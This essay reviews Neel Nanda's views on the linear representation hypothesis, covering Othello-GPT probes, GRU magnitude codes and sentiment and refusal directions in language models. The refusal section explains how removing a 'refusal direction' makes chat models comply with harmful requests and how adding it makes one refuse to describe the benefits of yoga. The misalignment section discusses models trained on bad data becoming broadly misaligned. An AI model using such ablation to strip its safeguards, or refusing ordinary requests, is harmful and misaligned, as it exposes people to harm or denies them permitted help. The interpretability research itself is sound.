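# Neel Nanda on the linear representation hypothesis and features

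## What Nanda claims, and how strongly

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of the numbers they compute. A language model would, for example, have one direction for "this text is in French" and another for "this text is computer code". Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, and has worked with the hypothesis since at least 2022. He joined DeepMind in 2023 after earning a mathematics degree at Cambridge, working under Chris Olah at Anthropic and doing independent research.

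The idea is older than modern language models. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, credit it to work on word vectors by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues in 2013. Nanda has therefore also called it the "Word2Vec Hypothesis", and illustrates it with the example that the vector for "king" is roughly a "male" direction plus a "royalty" direction.

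### Activations, features and directions

A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. Any list the network computes along the way is called an activation. The central one is the residual stream, which at each position in the text is the running sum of the earlier layers' outputs. Each layer takes this sum as input and adds its own output to it. In GPT-2 Small, an old model that researchers still like to study, the residual stream has 768 entries, so each of its activations is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

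A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally. Nanda's examples in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* include "this text is Python code" and "this text is a Bible verse".

In a simplified residual stream with three entries, "French" might have the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), a vector of length one. If the activation on one sentence is (2, 1, 2), its projection onto the French direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. If the activation on another sentence is (0.5, 3, 0.1), the vector is slightly longer, but its projection is only 0.38. Under the hypothesis, the first sentence is strongly French and the second is hardly French. No single entry contains this information, since the direction combines the first entry with the third.

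In a real model, researchers usually use a linear probe to find a candidate direction. They collect activations from French and non-French texts and train a linear classifier to tell them apart; the classifier's weights give the direction. Alain and Bengio used linear probes on vision models in 2016 and, according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), found that linear classifiers could extract features such as the presence of a cat more and more easily in deeper layers.

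A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and a powerful enough probe might compute the answer itself. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda imagines using GPT-3 as a probe on a very weak language model. GPT-3 would identify the adjectives whether or not the weak model had. A linear probe is much less able to compute the answer itself.

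Researchers test whether the model uses a direction by changing the activation partway through a run and letting the model carry on. Subtracting 2.8 times the French direction from (2, 1, 2) leaves (0.32, 1, −0.24), whose projection onto French is zero. Removing a direction or a component like this is called ablation. If the model then stops continuing the text in French, it was using the direction. Adding the vector should make the model more likely to continue in French.

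### The argument from architecture

Nanda's theoretical reason for expecting directions appears most fully in the glossary. It is short enough to set out as steps:

1. The main thing a transformer can do with its activations is linear algebra. It adds vectors and multiplies them by learned matrices, and multiplying by a matrix comes down to projecting onto directions and adding up the results.
2. If a feature is a direction, a later layer can get at it with one projection. A neuron can combine several features in one weighted sum, the features can vary independently, and the size of each projection records how strongly its feature is present.
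3. So directions are an "extremely natural" way for a model to represent things, and one should expect to find them.

The last step assumes that training, which adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors, tends to arrive at arrangements that later layers can use with little computation. Nanda mostly leaves this premise implicit. It seems plausible, but it is an empirical claim about training that can't be settled by linear algebra alone.

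Transformers also have non-linear parts. An MLP layer (the part that processes each position separately) has a non-linear function between its two matrices, and attention, which moves information between positions, contains another. Nanda argues in the Inside View interview that even a neuron receives its input linearly, because it can only project onto directions and add them up. This is true of a single neuron, but an MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, which together can compute functions of the residual stream that no single projection could. Such a layer could in principle decode a feature that the model had stored in a non-linear form.

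The argument therefore makes directions the efficient option, but it doesn't establish that models learn nothing else. Nanda sketches an exception for purely binary features, where only presence or absence matters. A model could pack three such features into one direction, with a component of 0.4 meaning feature A, 0.6 meaning B and 1.0 meaning C. This saves dimensions, but no single threshold separates B from both A and C, so a later layer would need extra neurons to read B. Nanda does not know how often that trade would be worth making. He points out that for many questions, such as whether the next pronoun will be male or female, the model has to combine evidence and represent degrees of confidence. Packing is a bad idea in those cases because the size of the component matters.

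Engels, Michaud and colleagues found another kind of exception in real models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* describes features that form circles and that models use in calculation.

### Three claims under one name

It is hard to say whether Nanda is right, partly because the name "linear representation hypothesis" covers several claims. Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom", but soon gave up on deciding whether it was true and tried to work out what it meant, counting at least three distinct meanings. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, then proposed a formal definition and connected it to what linear probes measure and what interventions control.

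For reading Nanda, it is more useful to divide the claims by how much they assert. The weakest, linear encoding, is that some linear function of the activation recovers the concept. The single-direction claim adds that one fixed vector carries the concept, so projecting the activation onto that vector is enough to read the concept, and moving the activation along it is enough to change the concept. The sparse-dictionary claim is that every activation, as a whole, is approximately a weighted sum of a few such vectors from a very large set.

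These don't always hold together. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a linear map onto the plane of that circle keeps all the information, but no single direction represents "day of the week". Or "French" might have a good direction while the rest of the activation has no tidy decomposition. A successful French probe would then be correct, but it would be very weak evidence for a dictionary.

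The argument from architecture also supports these claims unequally. It supports linear encoding best and the single-direction claim less well, because a layer that multiplies by a matrix can read two directions about as easily as one. It gives no reason to expect sparsity, which has to be justified by the fact that most concepts are irrelevant to most text inputs. Lewis Smith, a colleague and co-author of Nanda's, also separates some of these claims. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, he treats the linear representation hypothesis as only one of two theories behind the work on sparse autoencoders, the networks that researchers train to find dictionaries of features.

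### Nanda's statements from 2022 to 2025

In the 2022 glossary, Nanda explicitly presents "features as directions" as a hypothesis and calls the notion of a feature itself "fuzzy and non-rigorous". He distinguishes the hypothesis from the much weaker idea that activations represent features somehow, which requires only that a function of any form can recover them. He also distinguishes it from the stronger idea that each neuron stands for one feature, which he thought "at best only slightly true" of transformers. His hypothesis is that features are encoded linearly and that each has a single direction, so projecting onto that direction recovers the feature. Superposition, in which there are more features than dimensions, is a further possibility that the glossary covers in separate entries.

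The following March, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda wrote that his "best guess" was that networks form "decomposable, linear representations", where decomposable means that each feature can vary independently. He had just found a linear representation in a small network for the board game Othello, where earlier work had pointed to a non-linear one. He called this "moderate evidence" about models in practice and warned that generalising from a toy model to language models was speculative. In the paper version, released in September 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg describe the hypothesis as "controversial" and still without conclusive empirical support.

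In the Inside View interview, also from 2023, Nanda says this is the hypothesis he finds "most plausible". He gives the example of a coordinate that is 1 if the text is in English and 0 otherwise. This is the simplest version of the single-direction claim, and probably too simple, since he goes on to explain that models fit in extra features by using directions that are only almost at right angles, so a reading along one picks up a little of the others. "Most plausible" ranks the hypothesis above its rivals but leaves open how likely Nanda thought it was.

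In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk from July 2024, Nanda (2024) uses the same name for a different claim. He defines the linear representation hypothesis as the sparse dictionary claim, that activations are "sparse linear combinations of meaningful feature vectors". He says there is "a fair amount of evidence" for it but that nobody has proved it yet. When an audience member asked which widely accepted ideas in the field were most likely to turn out false, he named this one first. He thought it "extremely plausible" that the hypothesis is only partially true, with something non-linear underneath, though he did not think he had seen evidence of anything non-linear that was important. He expected most researchers to agree if pressed.

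That concession is only about whether encoding is linear. In his answer, Nanda does not discuss the separate doubts about whether the combinations are really sparse and whether there is one correct dictionary to find.

Nanda divides the claims differently again in another 2024 document, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*. There he states the dictionary claim with almost no hedging ("we believe"), but under the heading of superposition. He reserves the name "linear representation hypothesis" for what the Othello work had tested, and writes that it "survived falsification". His statements about the hypothesis from that year may therefore not all refer to the same claim.

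The most recent of these general statements is from July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said it is a common finding that a concept a model uses "just has a direction associated with it", and gave the example of a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. He called this "an incredibly valuable heuristic", though one that "doesn't necessarily seem universally true". Later he counted linear representation among the field's "pretty deep principles", and expected it to persist as models grow and as architectures and methods change. He was much less sure about particulars, and would not be surprised if a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought, represented deception differently from an ordinary language model.

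Nanda had become rather pessimistic about recovering the full dictionary of concepts. He still described models as compressing millions of concepts into their activations, but thought researchers would only ever get "noisy partial approximations" to that dictionary.

His confidence that models mostly use directions seems to have changed little over these three years, but he now presents the idea as a heuristic rather than a universal hypothesis. One solid counterexample refutes a universal hypothesis, whereas a heuristic fails only if exceptions are common or occur where people most need it to work. The 2025 position is therefore easier to defend and harder to test. Judging it depends largely on which exceptions count as "important", and Nanda has not given a criterion for that.

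### Why linearity matters to him

Nanda and colleagues say the hypothesis interests their field because the residual stream is a sum, and the projection of a sum is the sum of the projections. Suppose the activation (2, 1, 2) from the earlier example is the total of (0.5, 1, 0) from the word itself, (1, 0, 2) from an attention head and (0.5, 0, 0) from an MLP layer. Their projections onto the French direction are 0.3, 2.2 and 0.3, which add up to the original 2.8. The attention head contributed most of the total, so it is the component to study next. With a non-linear feature, the contributions generally can't be separated this way, because the effect of one component can depend on what all the others have added.

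Nanda wrote in the Othello post that a truly non-linear representation, one that the model could compute with directly, would have upset many of his beliefs about how computation maps onto activations and weights. It would also have made him "notably more pessimistic" about whether mechanistic interpretability could work at all. So he had a reason to want linearity to be true. He appears to have been aware that this could bias him, since he stresses in the glossary that the argument concerns what would be useful to a model, not what he would like it to do.

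Less may now depend on whether the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the DeepMind team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for work aimed directly at practical safety problems. An approximate direction can be enough for some of that work. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that what researchers take for the refusal direction is probably the refusal direction "plus a bunch of jitter". That is good enough for telling whether a model is about to refuse, but it will introduce errors into anything that needs precision.

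## Othello-GPT and whether concepts are encoded linearly

The best-known test of linear encoding uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc must enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the enclosed discs then change colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, and a disc may flip many times in a game.

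In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They trained it only to predict the next move from the list of moves so far, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

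### A result that looked non-linear

To test whether the activations encoded the board state, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes, which had a hidden layer, reduced the error to 1.7%. They still got about 25% wrong on the random network, so the probes' own computation couldn't explain the low error.

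The researchers then tested whether the model used what the non-linear probes had found. They picked a square to change and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board, repeating this at each layer from the middle of the network onwards. They compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the new board, counting the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. They concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

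Nanda saw two possible explanations. Either the model had a non-linear representation that it could use directly, or it had linear representations of some simpler features, from which the probe was computing the colours. He expected the second, but he counted the successful interventions as moderate evidence for the first. He later learned that Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing the colours from something linear, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, thought the representation was non-linear.

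### Mine and theirs

By looking at individual neurons, Nanda found that the model encoded pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. Some neurons were active on every other move. One seemed to respond to "D1 is white and E2 is black" on odd moves, when Black plays, and to the reverse on even moves. In both cases D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move. In hindsight, this is the natural encoding for a network that predicts both players' moves, because swapping all the colours and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged.

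A little algebra shows why the linear colour probes failed. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then c = m × p:

| Disc belongs to | Player to move | m | p | c = m × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| player to move | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
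| player to move | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| opponent | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| opponent | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the activation represents m and p linearly, each along its own direction. A linear probe predicts "black" when am + bp + k is positive. Getting both black rows right requires a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, which together imply k > 0. Getting both white rows right requires a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, which together imply k < 0. So no linear probe can get all four rows right. If the four cases are equally common, colour has no correlation with m or p, so the best-fitting values of a and b are zero.

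But a non-linear probe can compute c, since c = |m + p| − 1 and two hidden neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. Nanda guessed that the original probes had learned something like this.

The colour probes still scored about 75%, because the model linearly encodes whether a square is empty. A little under half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tests a simple classifier that uses who placed each disc and when, but doesn't compute flips. It gets 80% of squares right. In the same tests, the linear colour probe got 74.5% and a linear probe for mine, theirs or empty got 98.6%. The colour probe's score is therefore no evidence that the model tracks flips, but the mine/theirs score is strong evidence.

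Nanda and colleagues trained a separate probe at each layer of the original model and tested it on 1,000 held-out games. At one late layer, accuracy was 74.8% for linear colour probes, 98.7% for non-linear colour probes and 99.6% for linear mine/theirs probes. They also repeated the earlier intervention on 1,000 test cases, but added one vector at each layer instead of making step-by-step adjustments. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, for example, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 with no intervention to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the non-linear method.

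The new description also led to the discovery that some attention heads attend only to the player's own earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, and that the model linearly represents which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the direction for flipped discs changes the model's predictions, although less cleanly (0.49 errors, against 1.69 without the intervention).

Other researchers have reproduced the main result. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and found almost the same gap, about 75% for colour against 99.5% for mine and theirs. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, also got near-perfect edits with linear directions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello and concluded that all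 seven learn the board layout. However, Hazineh and colleagues also found that a one-layer network encoded the board linearly, but changing that encoding did not have the expected effect on its moves.

Olah's prediction was right, and Wattenberg became a co-author of the paper that showed it. This is better evidence than a successful probe would usually be, because informed people disagreed beforehand and the first results suggested that Olah was wrong. Nanda's verdict of "moderate evidence" was still reasonable. Othello has one exact description of its state, which is all a player needs to find the legal moves. Othello-GPT is also probably larger than its task requires, so it can use about 128 of its 512 dimensions for the board. A language model has far more to represent, and Nanda thinks it is always short of capacity.

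### Could a failed probe refute the hypothesis?

When the colour probe failed, Nanda looked for a different feature and found one that was linear. If researchers may always do this, no failed probe can count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis is even harder to refute because the projection of an activation onto any direction linearly encodes whatever property of the input it tracks.

Nanda and colleagues raise the problem themselves, using an example from Wattenberg. Suppose a model computes the gravitational force between two objects, and researchers find a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between the objects. Distances of 1, 2 and 3 give activations of 1, 4 and 9, so the neuron does not encode distance linearly. But it does linearly encode the square of the distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural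 feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

That seems too pessimistic, because the rest of the network can often show which feature the model uses. If later layers use the neuron's value directly to compute a force, the feature is squared distance. If they first take its square root, say to estimate a travel time, the model is storing distance in a non-linear form and decoding it. By this standard, there is good evidence for "mine" and "theirs". The rules of the game give a reason to expect them, attention heads sort moves by player, and adding the vector changes the predictions correctly, though any of these checks could have failed.

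The hypothesis is false if it covers everything that one can decode from a model. In Othello-GPT, a non-linear probe can read absolute colour almost perfectly, but a linear probe can't. The hypothesis therefore has to be about the variables that the model itself computes with. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, the gravity neuron may be an exception if distance and squared distance count as different, but it isn't one if they count as the same.

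A refutation would therefore need a variable that the model demonstrably uses. Researchers would have to look for linear versions of it, including simpler components such as m and p, and fail to find them. They would also have to show that the later computation works directly on the non-linear code. Li and colleagues had shown only that the model uses the variable. Even a complete refutation would concern one feature in one network, so it would not overturn Nanda's heuristic. Similarly, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), evidence that one feature is linear doesn't justify the same claim about another.

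### What the linear board leaves unexplained

If Othello-GPT first computes the board state and then uses it to find legal moves, the full board should appear at an earlier layer than the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by comparing the first layer at which probes got all 64 squares right with the first at which the model's top predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared before the full board, and this became more common towards the end. It still happened when the researchers required the probes to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that make those moves legal.

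They suggest that the model has simpler shortcuts for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But the model still uses its board representation late in the game, since editing it in the second half still worked, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without the edit. Hazineh and colleagues had less success with late-game edits and suspected that the model might then rely only on "surface statistics". But they edited one layer at a time, while Nanda and colleagues edited every layer, so the results need not conflict.

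*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a July 2024 report from a training programme that Nanda ran, examines how the model computes the board state. It suggests that the model probably uses many independent rules about small parts of the board rather than a compact algorithm. One rule is roughly "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are probably theirs". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistake.

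The report also found 610 neurons that each detect, almost without error, patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Removing such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average. Commenters objected that any algorithm would look like a collection of local checks if a network had to run it in parallel. The report's authors accept that a single algorithm may exist alongside the rules.

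None of this is evidence against linear encoding. A network can use untidy rules to compute a linear representation of the board, and neurons that detect patterns of "mine" and "theirs" can easily use that representation. But because the rules are untidy, finding the directions explains less of the model than one might hope.

The directions may be only part of the representation. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced the separate probe directions with one vector for each square, one for each colour and a shared matrix that combines them. They recovered the original linear probes from these parts, and suggest that directions may be "projections of more structured underlying representations". The board is still linearly decodable in their account, but a list of separate directions would miss how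 the squares relate to one another.

### Networks that store order by magnitude

The strongest counterexample to linear encoding comes from a different kind of network, the gated recurrent unit (GRU). In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat a random sequence of up to nine symbols. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps all its memory in a single vector, so after the last symbol that vector has to contain the whole sequence in order.

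The smallest networks did this by magnitude. Each symbol has one direction wherever it occurs, and its position determines how strongly the network adds it. Take a simplified case with two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the first three positions. The sequence A, B, A becomes

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The first entry is the largest, so the network outputs A. It then removes that A, leaving (0.01, 0.1), and outputs B. Removing the B leaves (0.01, 0), so the network outputs the final A. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations" because the network peels off one layer at a time.

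A linear probe can recover the first symbol here but not the second. The first entry has a 1 in the tenths place whenever the second symbol is A. If the third symbol is B, the second symbol is A when this entry is 0.1 or 1.1, and B when it is 0 or 1. No threshold separates 0.1 and 1.1 from 0 and 1, and the second entry doesn't help because it is always 1.11 minus the first.

Csordás and colleagues started from linear hypotheses. They searched for a separate set of dimensions for each position, then for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and tested each idea by swapping in the relevant part of another sequence's vector. Only after these attempts failed on the smallest networks did they try the onion. The table gives the share of interventions that produced the intended sequence:

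| Size of the GRU's vector | Separate dimensions per position | Separate dimensions per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion interventions also work on the large networks, which do have linear codes, so their success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. Two other findings support an onion code in the small networks. Their gates gradually let in less of each successive symbol, as an onion code requires. Ordinary linear and non-linear probes also failed to decode the whole sequence at once on networks of size 64, while a probe that decoded and removed the symbols in order was 98% accurate.

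This is much closer to a refutation than the first Othello result. The variable is obvious from the task, the researchers tried the natural linear alternatives, and the network's output step works directly on the layered code. The result disproves the claim that neural networks only learn linear encodings.

How far the code departs from linearity depends on the definition, though. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, which requires that a linear function can read the features back out. The GRU's vector is approximately a sum of scaled symbol vectors, so its representation is roughly linear, but its features are not linearly accessible. It therefore still fails the hypothesis as Nanda defined it in 2022, because he required projection to recover the feature.

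### Magnitude codes in transformers

The onion resembles the packing scheme in Nanda's 2022 glossary, which uses levels of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 for features A, B and C. But those levels work only if no two features occur at once, because A and B together would add up to 1.0, the level for C. The onion spaces its levels far enough apart to avoid such collisions, so it can hold several symbols at once, but the network has to read them in order.

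That limitation makes the code a poor fit for much of what a transformer does. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the contents of an onion representation can't be read in any order, and a transformer has less need to squeeze a sequence into one vector, since attention can look back at each earlier position. The code also disappeared as the GRUs grew. The researchers did not test any transformers, but they argue that large language models might be under similar pressure because these models represent an enormous number of features in a relatively small residual stream.

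*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) credits Csordás and colleagues with evidence from "reduced-scale LLMs", but their onion experiments used only GRUs. The paper calls the strong claim, that all features are linear, universal and separable directions, "almost certainly false for Transformer-based language models". That may well be right, but experiments on GRUs can't show it. The better evidence from transformers concerns circular features, which count against the idea that each feature is a single direction more than the idea that features are encoded linearly.

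Some evidence suggests that magnitude matters in transformers in another way. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that an activation's direction mostly governs where attention goes, while its length affects how strongly later layers process it and carries some information about grammatical structure. The paper presents this as a working hypothesis, and only for transformers with LayerNorm, which rescales activations before a layer processes them. It may not apply to models that use RMSNorm instead. The length of a whole activation is also a single number, which is very different from several features stacked at separate scales along the same direction.

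None of these studies shows an onion-like code in a large language model. This is only weak evidence that large language models don't have such codes, because most interpretability methods look for directions or linear subspaces. In the small GRUs, even a standard non-linear probe missed the code, and the researchers found it only after noticing the pattern in the gates.

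## Whether a concept has a single direction

Showing that a concept has a single direction takes more evidence than a successful probe, because the same vector must represent the concept in many contexts and control how the model uses it. Nanda co-wrote two of the best-known studies that offer such evidence, one on sentiment and one on refusal.

### Sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a direction that separates positive from negative text. They wrote short film reviews from templates ("I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it") and collected a model's activations on a few dozen adjectives. They computed a direction in five ways. The simplest method subtracted the average activation on negative words from the average on positive words. Another trained a linear probe. Two methods worked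 without labels, one by finding clusters and the other by finding the axis of greatest variation. The fifth, distributed alignment search, trained a direction so that changing the activation along it would change the model's output as much as possible.

In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the five directions were similar. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 between pairs of the five, and never exceeded 0.03 between any of the five and a random direction. Tigges and colleagues call the five "noisy approximations of the same singular direction". Some of the noise is large, since a cosine of 0.73 is an angle of 43 degrees. All five methods used the same adjectives, which makes agreement more likely.

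The interventions are better evidence. In the model Pythia-1.4b, the researchers paired texts of opposite sentiment and swapped only the component of their activations along a candidate sentiment direction. With the direction found by distributed alignment search, this reversed the model's sentiment prediction for all of the template reviews and for 53.5% of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews. The direction from the difference of averages was less effective (82% and 17%), and a random direction had almost no effect. Using two or three dimensions in the search instead of one lowered the Treebank figure to 49% and 39%, respectively. That favours a single direction, although the extra dimensions may have overfitted the templates.

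They also removed the direction from a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, and tested it on Treebank reviews it had previously classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. The direction therefore carried most of what the model used for this task, but not all of it.

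Removing the direction only at commas caused an 18-point drop, nearly half of that loss, though a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model apparently stores the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation mark and uses it later. In stories where one character loves parties and another hates them, changing what the model had stored at the commas affected its answer about as much as changing the phrases themselves. Full stops had the same role, and mattered more when the researchers inserted irrelevant text after the phrases. These results make it less likely that the direction is only a property of emotional words.

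Tigges and colleagues were still unsure whether sentiment has a single direction. They suspected that the direction might split into more specific kinds of sentiment. They also found a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If "charged" is (1, 0) and "sentiment" is (0, 1), positive words lie along (1, 1) and negative words along (1, −1). One could equally start with the positive and negative directions and derive the other two. So there are clearly two directions here, but one can't tell from the geometry which two are the real features.

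### Refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They again used the difference of averages, this time between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. For example, if the average activations are (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 1), the direction is their difference, (2, 0, 1). Averaging removes most of what is specific to each request, and subtracting removes whatever the two groups share, such as being instructions in English.

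When the researchers removed the refusal direction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Few findings in the field have such strong causal support across so many models.

The claim that there is only one such direction has held up less well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for directions by optimisation instead of taking a difference of averages. They found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone here is the set of all weighted sums of a few perpendicular vectors, with no negative weights. Directions sampled from inside the cone also controlled refusal, though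 less reliably as the number of dimensions grew.

A direction can be enough to control a behaviour without being the whole representation. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses whenever a + b is greater than 3, where a and b are the activation's components along two perpendicular directions. Harmful requests have a = 2 and b = 2, and harmless ones have a = 0 and b = 0.

| Request | Change | a + b | Refuses? |
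|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | none | 4 | yes |
| harmful | remove a | 2 | no |
| harmful | remove b | 2 | no |
| harmless | none | 0 | no |
| harmless | add 4 to a | 4 | yes |
| harmless | add 4 to b | 4 | yes |

A researcher who found only *a* or only *b* would see it pass both tests and might conclude that it was the refusal direction. Every mixture of the two with positive weights also passes, so this model has a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions.

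But the example also shows why a cone is weaker evidence against a single direction than it seems. The model's decision depends on one projection, onto (1, 1), and the other vectors work because they overlap with that one. Wollschläger and colleagues have a stronger result. They found that two perpendicular refusal directions were not independent, since removing one could still weaken the other in later layers. They then searched for directions where removing one leaves the others unchanged at every layer, and found several. Each was less effective than the one before, but their effects partly added up. This is hard to explain if they are all imperfect copies of one vector, though they may still contribute to one final decision.

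*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this kind of picture. It compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request is too vague, and finds a distinct direction for each. Yet steering along any of them has much the same effect. The paper attributes this to a shared core, plus parts specific to each category, which shape the style of the refusal.

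In 2025 Nanda said that researchers have probably found the refusal direction "plus a bunch of jitter", which suggests that there is one true direction and that their estimate of it is inexact. This describes the sentiment results quite well. It is probably too simple for refusal, because there are independent directions that each control the behaviour, and an inexact estimate of a single direction would not explain them.

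### Harmfulness and refusal

It is also unclear what the refusal direction represents. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests, so comparing harmful and harmless prompts mixes the model's judgement of the request with its decision about how to reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the two using requests where they differ, such as harmless requests that a model refuses. At the last word of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

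They then added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". The test is clever because it distinguishes two directions that both make the model refuse ordinary requests. A reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction may be fairly shallow, and encode words of refusal more than the act of declining.

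*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, where the two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.16. These findings are compatible with the causal result of Arditi and colleagues, but they mean that a direction can reliably control a behaviour while its label remains partly a guess.

### Misalignment

The same issue arises with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues, including Nanda, find that models trained on different bad datasets converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment, and that researchers can use it to control the bad behaviour. They also find a linear representation of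 the narrow behaviour alone, which a model learns if training includes a penalty for departing from its original outputs. The general version fits the training data better and is more stable, which may explain why models learn it by default.

Researchers now dispute how widely the direction is shared. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the directions in earlier work by Soligo and colleagues mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, but they do not always transfer. The paper compares a version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on insecure code with one trained on bad medical advice. Removing the medical version's misalignment direction made that version less misaligned but made the code version more misaligned. So some datasets may share a direction, but a model's misalignment direction seems to depend on how it became misaligned.

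### Days on a circle

One can argue that a single direction is roughly right for sentiment and refusal, and that what it leaves out is detail. Some other concepts don't fit a single direction. Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for such concepts, but first had to define what would count as one. Being two-dimensional isn't enough, because any two features can be plotted together on a plane.

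They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if one can rotate and shift its axes so that it splits into two parts in either of these ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. Latitude and longitude may be like this.
- The parts never occur together. Breeds of dog may be like this, if each breed has its own direction and a text mentions one at a time.

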